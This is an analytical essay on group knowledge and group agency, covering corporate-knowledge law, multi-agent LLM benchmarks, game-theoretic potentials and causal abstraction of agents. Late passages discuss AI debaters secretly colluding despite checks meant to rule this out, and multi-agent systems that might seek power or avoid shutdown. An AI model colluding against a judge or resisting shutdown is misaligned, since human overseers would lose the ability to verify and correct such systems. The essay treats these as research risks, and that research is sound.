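Let *p* be the claim that the patient took the heart drug, and *q* the claim that the antibiotic would harm him. The nurse knows *p*, and the pharmacist knows that if *p* is true, so is *q*. Let *K*ᵢ be the set of situations that member *i*'s knowledge leaves open, meaning those that could be the actual one for all she knows. She knows *q* if *q* is true in every situation in *K*ᵢ. The group has distributed knowledge of *q* if *q* is true in every situation in

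*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ,

which is the set of situations that no member can rule out.

| Situation | For the nurse | For the pharmacist | For both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* true, *q* true | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| *p* true, *q* false | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| *p* false, *q* true | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| *p* false, *q* false | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

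The nurse doesn't know *q*, because for all she knows the two drugs are safe together. The pharmacist doesn't know it either, because for all she knows the patient never took the heart drug. Only the first situation fits both what the nurse knows and what the pharmacist knows, and *q* is true in it.

Distributed knowledge is always consistent because nobody can know something false, so no member rules out the actual situation. Beliefs can be false, so combining them can produce a contradiction. In the contract case, Judges A and B disagree about both the contract and the breach, so no situation fits both judges' opinions. The nurse and the pharmacist only need to talk to combine what they know, but the judges need a voting rule to reach a common view.

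Under this definition, people also know everything that follows from what they know, however hard it is to work out. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

Distributed knowledge does not by itself affect what a group does. If the pharmacist had known instead that the two drugs were safe together, the doctor would still have prescribed the antibiotic and the patient would still have taken it. Since the danger made no difference to what the hospital did, List's functional definition gives us no reason to say that the hospital believed the combination was dangerous.

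The hospital can act on the danger only if something brings the two facts together. The nurse might phone the pharmacist, or she might enter the heart drug in a computer that checks new prescriptions against a list of dangerous combinations. The computer may then block the antibiotic before anyone learns of the danger, in which case the program represents *q* but no person knows it. The clerk at the medicines agency does the same job.

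A court that votes on reasons also has a way of combining them. Porello points out that the judges who infer the verdict from the reasons may be a minority, so the inference takes place only at the collective level, through the court's procedure. In the hospital without the computer, neither the individual members nor the group makes the inference.

A process that combines information can also lose some of it. Porello imagines three smoke sensors in different parts of a room, all connected to one alarm. If the alarm rings only when all three sensors detect smoke, it will stay silent during a fire whose smoke has reached only two of them.

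### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a group in which instruments and routines did much of the combining. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how a navigation team on a U.S. Navy helicopter carrier worked out where the ship was. Near land, the team went through the same steps every few minutes:

1. Sailors on the two sides of the ship sighted landmarks through telescopic sights and read off their compass bearings.
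2. They reported the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log.
3. A plotter drew a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported bearing. The ship had to be somewhere on that line.
4. The plotter marked the ship's position where three such lines met, or in the small triangle they formed.

Each bearing is consistent with every position along one line, and only the point where the three lines meet is consistent with all three bearings. By drawing the lines, the plotter in effect finds the overlap in the formula for distributed knowledge. The sailors who take the bearings don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks. The plotter also relies on a chart based on the work of surveyors who may have died long before the voyage.

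Hutchins argued that the crew and their instruments formed a system with cognitive abilities that no crew member had alone. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), research in this tradition treats external representations such as charts as part of the thinking, not just as places to store finished thoughts.

Even if the whole bridge does the thinking, at least one person and one record hold the answer by the time the crew acts on it. Until the plotter draws the lines, no person or record holds the ship's position, since the log contains only bearings and the chart shows only the landmarks. Afterward, the position is marked on the chart, and the plotter has seen it and can tell the officers. If the plotter then fell ill, a replacement could read the position off the chart.

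According to Hutchins, the crew also arrived at a new division of work before any member recognized it. The ship lost power while entering harbor, and its main compass failed. For each bearing, the plotter and the recorder now had to add several numbers that the compass had previously made unnecessary. They divided the arithmetic in one way after another, making mistakes, until they settled into a stable pattern. But this was an unplanned pattern in how they worked, not a goal or a belief about the ship's position. Each man still knew which numbers he was adding, and the results still went onto the chart.

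### What the bank knew

American law sometimes treats a company as knowing whatever its employees know between them. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals decision from the First Circuit, concerned a law that required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

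A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies. McDonough and two former head tellers stood trial with the bank, but none of the three was convicted.

The trial judge had given the jurors two ways to find that the bank knew about its duty to report. The jurors could find this if any one employee had learned of the duty in the course of the job, or if several employees each understood part of the duty and the parts added up to the whole, because "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know". One employee might know, for example, that the bank had to report large cash withdrawals, and another that several checks cashed together counted as one withdrawal.

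The bank objected that this would make it a criminal for poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction and the convictions. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among employees, so a company could otherwise escape liability because no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

The jury could not convict on pooled knowledge alone. It also had to find that the bank had acted willfully, either because an employee had willfully failed to file a report or because the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. At least one employee had also put the facts together. A former teller testified that she had learned from a head teller that the withdrawals were reportable, and that this head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

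### Why intent is harder to add up

In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let pooled knowledge prove fraud under the False Claims Act. Science Applications (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. It had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for businesses involved in such recycling. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment, and the judgment against it came to about $6.5 million.

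The Act covers companies that know their claims are false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth. Under the judge's instruction, the jury could have found SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The D.C. Circuit held that the instruction would allow a company to be punished for essentially negligence. It threw out the fraud judgment and ordered a new trial, although it thought a jury could have found that particular employees knew enough to make the company liable.

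The same court had already been skeptical of piecing together a company's intent from what different employees did or knew. In a 1996 case against Air France, it said that several employees' careless acts can't combine into a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, the company in Lackey's example, it doubted that a court could infer an intent to defraud just because a company's public statements contradicted what its employees knew between them.

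In the SAIC case, the court distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because proof of intent there had depended on particular employees. That reading is questionable, because the jury in the bank case could also have relied on the bank's flagrant indifference as an organization. The court also reasoned, more convincingly, that a company that organizes itself so that nobody learns the truth may already be liable for deliberate ignorance or recklessness, so there is less need to pretend that it knew.

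A good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently is that an intention is supposed to explain why a company did something, and knowledge that nobody has combined can't. If no employee had combined the facts about McDonough's withdrawals, the bank would have behaved exactly like a bank whose employees lacked one of those facts. The collective knowledge doctrine is easier to defend as a rule about what companies ought to find out, since it gives them a reason to make their employees share information.

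### Reading intent from a company's systems

Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that companies reveal their states of mind in their policies, practices and other systems, including automated ones. She compares a company to a cook whose actions in following a cake recipe show an intention to bake a cake. A food processor might beat the eggs, or a helper might beat them in the mistaken belief that this will ruin the cake. The helper's aims don't matter as long as each step follows the recipe.

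Bant thinks a company that claims its system caused harm by mistake should have to prove it, and that this excuse becomes much harder to believe if the harm keeps happening and the company never changes the system.

Bant also assumes that companies know the critical features of their systems, because otherwise the systems would work only by luck. This assumption is narrower than the instruction in the *Bank of New England* case, which credited the bank with the sum of its employees' knowledge, whether or not the bank used it. On Bant's account, the hospital with the prescription computer knows which drug combinations to block. The hospital without it probably doesn't know that the antibiotic endangers this patient, since none of its routines connects the two facts. But if such accidents kept happening and the hospital changed nothing, Bant would treat its inaction as evidence of its choices.

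The High Court of Australia gave this approach some support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses that the government funded through student loans. It removed safeguards from its enrollment process, although it knew that unsuitable people, or people who didn't realize what they were signing up for, might remain enrolled long enough for it to claim their fees. The court unanimously found the college's conduct unconscionable, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, a law firm's summary. The lack of evidence that the decision makers wanted students to come to harm made no difference, according to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*.

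The seven judges agreed on the result, but not all of them adopted Bant's reasoning. Bant reports that two of them, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning consistent with her model to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Edelman, who preferred the term "systems liability", held that a court could find a company's state of mind without first finding a person who had it. Bant thinks two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, and the legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong also counts them as supporting it. Bant describes the court's endorsement as partial.

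The case doesn't establish that a company can intend something nobody in it knows about. The court also held the college's acting chief executive liable for being knowingly involved, so at least one person knew the essential facts.

Bant and Edelman appear to disagree about systems that nobody in charge has approved. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of a company's senior people. Bant thinks this is too narrow, because executives could then escape responsibility by not knowing about a long-standing bad practice. Suppose each office of a college drops a different check to save time, and together they remove every safeguard. On Edelman's wording, the college may not have intended the resulting system. On Bant's account, it may come to intend the system by leaving it in place, though by then someone at the college has probably learned of the problem from complaints.

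### Whether groups of language models combine what they know

People in groups tend to discuss what several of them already know, and often fail to share facts that only one of them has. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has favor a wrong answer and the facts members hold separately reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) summarizes four decades of this research, starting with a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus. A 2012 meta-analysis found that groups with hidden profiles were much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

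Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. But each agent also has one fact of its own:

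- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. The agents aren't told that their information differs, so they have to discover this by talking.

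On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before discussion and 38.5 percent afterward. When they had all the facts from the start, they chose correctly 60.4 percent of the time. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8 percent before discussion to 23.3 percent afterward, but scored 73.3 percent when they had all the facts. Across the full benchmark and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1 percent in groups and 98.1 percent alone with all the facts.

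Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents had failed to share the facts or failed to reason from them.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarized each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shared one or two facts and questioned the leading option before the vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
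| Each agent revealed all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could nearly always combine the facts once every fact was in the conversation. But when the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, accuracy on the three original tasks reached only 46.7 percent.

Adding a member can never reduce a group's distributed knowledge, because the new member's knowledge can only rule out more situations. But adding a member can make the group's knowledge harder to use. Discussion improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. This is weak evidence of a steady decline, since the study tested each of the larger sizes on only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may share information more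 readily.

Han tested a fixed procedure for sharing information. In each puzzle, 16 cards carried clues to which of 12 answers was correct. Worker models copied their clues into a standard form, a program checked the copies against the cards, and the valid ones went into a shared table. Another model then read the table and gave the answer.

| Workers and cards | Share of decisive clues in the table | Puzzles with enough clues to fix the answer | Accuracy |
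|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With this procedure, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion by 58 percentage points, although both made the same number of calls. Han's explanation is that even a strong reasoner can't use clues it never receives, and he expects the advantage to disappear if a capable model can gather the clues itself.

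The complete table has enough clues to determine the answer but doesn't state it. For example, one clue might rule out K and E, and the others would rule out every remaining option but one. Until the last model works through the clues, the system has them all in one place, but nothing in it represents the answer.

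## Inferring a group's objective from its joint behavior

An observer who can't see what a group's members know or want can still watch what the group does. If the group acts as if it were trying to keep some quantity low, the observer can attribute that objective to it. Under the behavioral test, the attribution is correct if it predicts what the group does, including after someone changes its circumstances.

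*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. Other things can look purposeful without being agents. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

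They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and on the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, but nobody can tell from watching it whether it wants the cheese or just likes heading right. The two kinds of mouse behave differently if the ice gets worse and they slip three times out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will then head left to end up on the right, while a mouse that just likes heading right will carry on as before.

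### Four agents and two servers

Suppose four AI agents each have a job to run and must choose between two servers. On server A, each agent waits as many minutes as there are agents using the server. On server B, each agent waits 2.5 minutes, regardless of how many agents use it. Each agent tries only to minimize its own wait.

If one agent is on A, any agent on B can cut its wait from 2.5 minutes to 2 by switching to A. If three are on A, any of them can cut its wait from 3 minutes to 2.5 by leaving. With two on A, no agent can gain by switching. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

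An observer might guess that the group is trying to minimize the total time its members spend waiting. But the total is lowest with one agent on A. What the group does minimize is a quantity that the economist Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973, now called the potential. With *n* agents on A, it is

Φ(*n*) = (1 + 2 + … + *n*) + 2.5 × (4 − *n*).

| Agents on A | Total wait | Potential | Who gains by switching? |
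|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Agents on B |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Agents on B |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | Nobody |
| 3 | 11.5 | 8.5 | Agents on A |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | Agents on A |

The potential is what the total wait would be if the agents joined the servers one at a time and later arrivals never delayed earlier ones. None of the agents has reason to care about it, but it predicts their behavior because, whenever one agent switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's wait. If an agent leaves A when *n* agents are using it, the potential loses *n* minutes and gains 2.5, and the agent's wait also goes from *n* minutes to 2.5. Every selfish switch therefore lowers the potential, and switching stops when no single switch can lower it further.

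Other objectives are also consistent with having two agents on A. The group might be trying to keep the servers equally busy, or to keep the number of agents on A as close as possible to B's wait in minutes minus one half. An observer can test these guesses by changing the servers.

| Objective | Original servers | B's wait rises to 3.5 | A's waits double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the potential | 2 on A | 3 on A | 1 on A |
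| Minimize the total wait | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep the servers equally busy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep A near B's wait minus one half | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| What the agents do | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Only the potential, recalculated for the new waits, is right every time. As long as A's speed stays the same, the last rival objective is also right however B's wait changes, because it ranks the possible outcomes exactly as the potential does. An observer who could change only server B could therefore never tell which of the two was correct.

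The objective also depends on the agents' incentives. Suppose the owner of the servers charges each agent on A a fee for every minute of delay it causes the others, and the agents mind the fee for one minute as much as a one-minute wait. With *n* agents on A, each is charged for *n* − 1 minutes, so its wait and fee together are equivalent to a wait of 1 minute with one agent on A, 3 with two and 5 with three. The potential becomes (1 + 3 + 5 + …) + 2.5 × (4 − *n*), which equals the total wait. One agent now uses A, and the group minimizes the total wait even though its members are as selfish as before.

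Economists have asked the same question about firms. A monopolist maximizes its profit, and a competitive market behaves as if someone were maximizing social welfare. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) asks whether a few rival firms also act as if a single agent were maximizing a "fictitious" objective. Slade derived the exact conditions under which they do, and showed that an equilibrium that doesn't maximize this objective is almost always unstable.

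The four agents can minimize the potential even if no agent, file or program represents it. Objectives that an observer attributes in this way can therefore easily satisfy the strongest of the four claims about groups, that nothing in the group represents the attitude. The group passes the behavioral test for desiring a low potential, but it doesn't have that desire on List's functional definition, because no state of the agents or the servers has the role of specifying a low potential.

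### A consumer who disagrees with all consumers

Macroeconomists often model millions of consumers as one "representative" consumer, whose purchases match what all the real consumers buy in total. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that the representative may prefer one situation to another when every real consumer has the opposite preference. He credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who in 1984 described two consumers with fixed shares of total income. Their representative bought exactly what the two bought together, but preferred the first of two situations when both of them preferred the second.

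This can happen because economists choose the representative's preferences to reproduce total purchases, and they can't tell from the totals who is better off. But it can't happen if the consumers' combined income in the first situation would also have paid for everything they bought in the second. At least one of them could then have afforded her own purchases from the second situation, and she bought something else, so she doesn't prefer the second. Complete disagreement is possible only when their income wouldn't have covered those purchases, and the economist has inferred the representative's preference from purchases made at other prices and incomes.

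The employees who rejected the pay sacrifice at least held a vote that committed their company to it, whereas nobody decided anything on behalf of the two consumers. If an economist used a model that perfectly predicts the consumers' shopping to recommend the first situation because "society" prefers it, the economist would be recommending something that both consumers dislike.

A representative agent may also stop predicting a group's behavior when policy changes. Kirman cites a 1991 study of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The new rules affected only some investors, so the representative agent that matched the market before the change did not match it afterward. Economists could construct another one only after seeing the new behavior.

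Sometimes no representative fits. Consumers who are each consistent can, as a group, choose *x* when *y* is available and later choose *y* when *x* is available, which a textbook consumer never does. Kirman and a coauthor showed that such inconsistency can arise even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under strong restrictions, such as people's utility being linear in what they receive. So if "objective" means a standard preference over goods, not every group has one.

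### A learner whose parts don't seek the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. One common design, called actor-critic, has two parts. The critic is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither part has getting more reward as its own objective. The critic meets its objective if it accurately predicts a terrible result, and the actor meets its objective if it chooses a bad action that the critic overrates.

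Together, however, the actor and the critic seek the reward. Suppose action 1 leads to a sunny spot 80 percent of the time and action 0 leads to one 30 percent of the time. The program gets a reward 90 percent of the time in the sun and 20 percent of the time in the shade. The critic learns to predict 0.76 for action 1 and 0.41 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the reward rates for sun and shade, the critic learns to predict 0.34 for action 1 and 0.69 for action 0, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that cared only about the reward would have made the same choices.

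Kenton and colleagues suggested that this system could be drawn as either two agents or one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) write in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for drawing it as one. The choice matters for safety analysis. Under a standard method for finding incentives in such diagrams, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to influence its surroundings, yet the program as a whole learns to do so. An engineer who checked each part separately would miss this. Jørgensen and colleagues worry more generally that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.

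Neither part of the actor-critic program holds the program's objective, but the critic's predictions represent the expected reward and guide the actor, whereas nothing represents the potential. The program resembles an organization in which one office has the information and another has the drive to act. The program pursues the reward only while the actor and critic stay connected. If someone froze the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1.

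### When one agent can stand in for several

To justify the drawing with one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the same answers about the effects of interventions. Checking this takes two translations. One, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for example by counting the agents on server A and ignoring which ones they are. The other, ω, does the same for interventions. For every intervention *y* that ω covers, the following two calculations must agree:

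1. Make the change *y* in the detailed model, let every agent respond, and translate the outcome with τ.
2. Translate the change with ω, make it in the simple model, and let the single agent respond.

In symbols, *P*(τ(*V*) after *y*) = *P**(*V** after ω(*y*)), where *V* and *V** are the outcomes in the two models and *P* and *P** are their probabilities. If the agents could settle in more than one way, the two models must allow the same set of possibilities. An abstraction is "strong" if every possible change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

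The actor-critic program meets the strong condition. The simple model drops the critic and has one agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This agent makes the same calculation that the critic makes for the actor, so the two models always produce the same action, whatever the chances of sun and reward. The result covers changes to the world but not tampering with the critic, because the critic has no counterpart in the simple model.

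The four agents on the servers also pass, if the interventions are changes in the waits and no agent picks its server at random. In the simple model, a single agent chooses how many of the four use server A to minimize the potential.

Sharing a goal isn't enough for a group to pass the test. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each receive 2 if they both choose option 1, 1 if they both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always get 2. But two separate agents may settle on option 0, because either would get nothing by switching alone. The detailed model therefore allows two outcomes and the simple model only one, so the pair fails a test that four selfish agents pass. If each agent instead chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice, they would reach 2 and count as a single agent.

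The comparison also assumes that the agents settle into stable strategies. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that learning agents may keep cycling through strategies and that their models don't capture this.

### Ruling out a higher-level agent

It would be useful to know when a group can't be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. It concerns what they call a non-trivial agent, whose policy (its rule for acting on what it observes) differs in at least two settings. The result says that a group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold:

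1. The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
2. Each member of the group follows a fixed policy, whatever changes elsewhere.
3. The simple model keeps all the differences among the members' observations.

Suppose every thermostat in a building turns on its heater when its room falls below 20 degrees. If an electrician rewires the heaters to cool the rooms, the thermostats will still turn them on below 20 degrees. The proof applies the same reasoning to any two settings of the simple model. By the first condition, changes in the detailed model can produce both settings. By the second, the members respond to the same observations in the same way in both. By the third, the group's observations in the simple model determine what each member observed, so the group's policy is also the same in both.

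The third condition is needed because a summary can make fixed rules look flexible. Suppose the simple model records only the average temperature of two rooms. If both are at 20 degrees, no heater is on. If one is at 10 and the other at 30, the average is the same but one heater is on. Someone who knew only the average temperature might conclude from the heaters that the building had changed its policy.

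How much the result rules out depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat together with its designers does adapt, since the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater cooled the room. They likewise argue that a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent under their definition, but the training process that produced it is. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs might give some assurance that AI systems debating before a human judge are not secretly working together. But two debaters that learned to collude in training and then stopped learning would follow fixed policies, so the proposition would rule out a non-trivial collective agent even though they were still colluding.

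### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how nearly a group behaves like one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from everyone's.

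The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². If each country does the best it can given what the others do, its pollution is

*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The interventions made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn how each one changed the countries' values of *A*/*B*, then tested the model's predictions on 500 new ones. They compared the model with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

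| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level that maximizes the sum of their utilities. Payments give citizens an incentive to report honestly, and serve much the same purpose as the charge for using server A. Utilities of this form add up to a utility of the same form, so the country model is exactly right by construction, and the remaining error comes from estimation. Under the median rule, the country chooses the median of its citizens' preferred levels. The country model is not guaranteed to fit this rule, so its success here is more informative.

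Under the third rule, a citizen chosen at random decides for each country. After each draw, the country pursues that citizen's objective exactly. The model still fails, because the objective changes with every draw and a model that makes one definite prediction can't account for who will be drawn.

### Whether some objective fits any behavior

Critics can object that the behavioral test is too easy to pass. If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, anything it does is the best it can do, so every rock, river and crowd acts optimally for a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this point, which researchers who infer rewards from behavior have known for decades, but reply that a model with constant utility is never wrong only because it makes no predictions.

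Their requirement that an agent be non-trivial removes some of these cases. The rock in the pipe does not qualify because it does the same thing in every setting. But the policy only has to change between two settings, and the utility function doesn't have to explain the change. A weathervane points in different directions in different winds. If we count the wind as part of the setting and give the weathervane a constant utility function, every direction is equally good for it, so it qualifies as a non-trivial agent even though it has no preferences. A better requirement would be that, in each of the two settings, the objective rule out what the agent does in the other.

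Even that would leave a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer must infer both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Many combinations fit equally well:

- The person wants certain things and pursues them sensibly, with some familiar human biases.
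- The person wants the exact opposite and always does what serves that want worst.
- The person wants only to do, at each moment, whatever it is they do.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help us choose among these combinations. The second is about as simple as the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that combinations like the third are simpler. By the same reasoning, the four agents on the servers might form a group that wants a high potential and is very bad at getting it.

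Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by stipulating how an agent responds, usually by assuming that it does the best it can for its objective. Under that assumption, interventions can reveal a lot about the objective. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that if a person is fully rational and the observer can design a series of tasks, the observer can work out the person's objective. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments an observer has studied differ enough in how actions lead to results, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even if the observer has not fully identified it. The doubled waits on server A helped in this way, because they distinguished two objectives that changes to server B could not distinguish.

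Interventions test a proposed objective less strictly if the observer may revise it after each one, as the network did for the simulated countries. It set the five values of *A*/*B* afresh for every intervention, using information about all 1,000 citizens. Some set of values will fit any five pollution levels, because setting each country's *A*/*B* to 2*q* + 2(*D*/*B*)*Q* makes the formula for the countries' equilibrium give exactly those levels. A flexible enough network could therefore have matched any fixed link between citizens' preferences and pollution, even if no objective made sense of the countries' behavior. The 88.6 percent improvement shows that the results of median voting are predictable and those of the random dictator are not, but it is weaker evidence that the countries act as agents. A stricter test would let the network use only a country's own citizens to set that country's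 *A*/*B*, so that the model would have to predict how each country responds to the others.

Another proposal counts a system as an agent if its behavior can be described more briefly by stating an objective than by listing its actions. Kenton and colleagues object that the description of a choice between two options is already too short to compress. They also object that the method uses only the system's actual behavior, so it may mistake a rock for an agent.

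Knowing something about a group's members is often the best way to judge whether an objective attributed to the group will still predict its behavior when conditions change. Suppose the engineers who run the two servers let the agents pay one another. When two agents are on A, one can pay the other to leave, because the one that stays saves a minute and the one that leaves loses only half a minute. They make the deal, which leaves one agent on A and raises the potential from 8 to 8.5. A group whose goal was a low potential would have turned the deal down. An observer who had watched the agents through a hundred changes in the servers' speeds would not have expected this, but anyone who knew that each agent just wanted a short wait could have predicted it.

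## Whether an AI system can have an instrumental goal that none of its components has

The four agents on the two servers kept the potential low only until they could pay one another, because none of them had the goal of keeping it low. A system with an instrumental goal would keep pursuing that goal despite changes like this one for as long as it served the system's task, and would drop it once it no longer did.

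Some AI researchers think a system of many agents could have an instrumental goal that none of its agents has. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that seeking power or avoiding shutdown might help a group of agents with its task even if neither helps any single agent. They distinguish such goals from abilities. An AI tool that plans research, another that predicts how molecules behave and a third that makes chemicals could together design a dangerous compound that none could design alone, but this doesn't mean the combination is trying to design one.

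In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that groups of very capable agents, such as fully automated corporations, may have "representational and motivational states distinct from their constituents", citing List and Pettit. But a group's goal can be distinct from its members' goals either because every member rejects it or because nothing in the group represents it. List and Pettit's work supports only the first possibility, since the groups they describe have boards, clerks and minutes that represent what the group has decided.

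### What counts as a belief or a goal in an AI system

List applied his theory to AI in a 2021 paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He compares companies with AI systems because both can be goal-directed agents without being human, so both raise the question of who is responsible for what they do. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List literally means that firms, courts and states are agents. He requires an agent to have beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them. A group can meet these requirements even if its members aren't people, so a group of AI models could qualify, just as a board of directors could.

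*Beyond Personhood* (2024) finds all three features in a single language model. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes as it reads) represent how things are. The user's prompt and the model's fine-tuning specify what it is to bring about, and it acts by producing text. None of this has to resemble human thought. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of a robot that navigates a room and does complicated work there without having humanlike beliefs about it. Likewise, a model can oppose a purchase, in the sense that matters for voting, without feeling reluctant.

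If a prompt can give a model a goal, then a model in a group can get its goals from other models. A worker model told to "find cheaper storage" has that goal while the instruction is in its context, the text it is working from. But it may not endorse the goal. An engineer could check by giving another copy of the model the same facts without the instruction and asking whether the company should look for cheaper storage.

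### Voting, coordinating and trading

Suppose a company wants AI models to run its data center. It could have the models vote on each decision, put one model in charge of several specialized models, or give each model a budget and let them trade.

| Design | What represents the facts | What specifies the goal | What acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that vote | The recorded votes | The questions, and the rule that turns votes into orders | Whatever carries out the orders |
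| Coordinator with workers | The workers' reports and the coordinator's context | The coordinator's plan | The workers |
| Agents that trade | Prices, and what each agent knows | Each agent's own instructions, but nothing for the whole market | Each agent separately |

Five models that vote on whether an email is spam produce only an aggregate attitude, like the average of three weather forecasts, and voting alone doesn't make them a group agent. They come closer to being one if the system stores the results, keeps later decisions consistent with them, and acts on them. The system can then reach verdicts that every voter rejects, just as a committee can.

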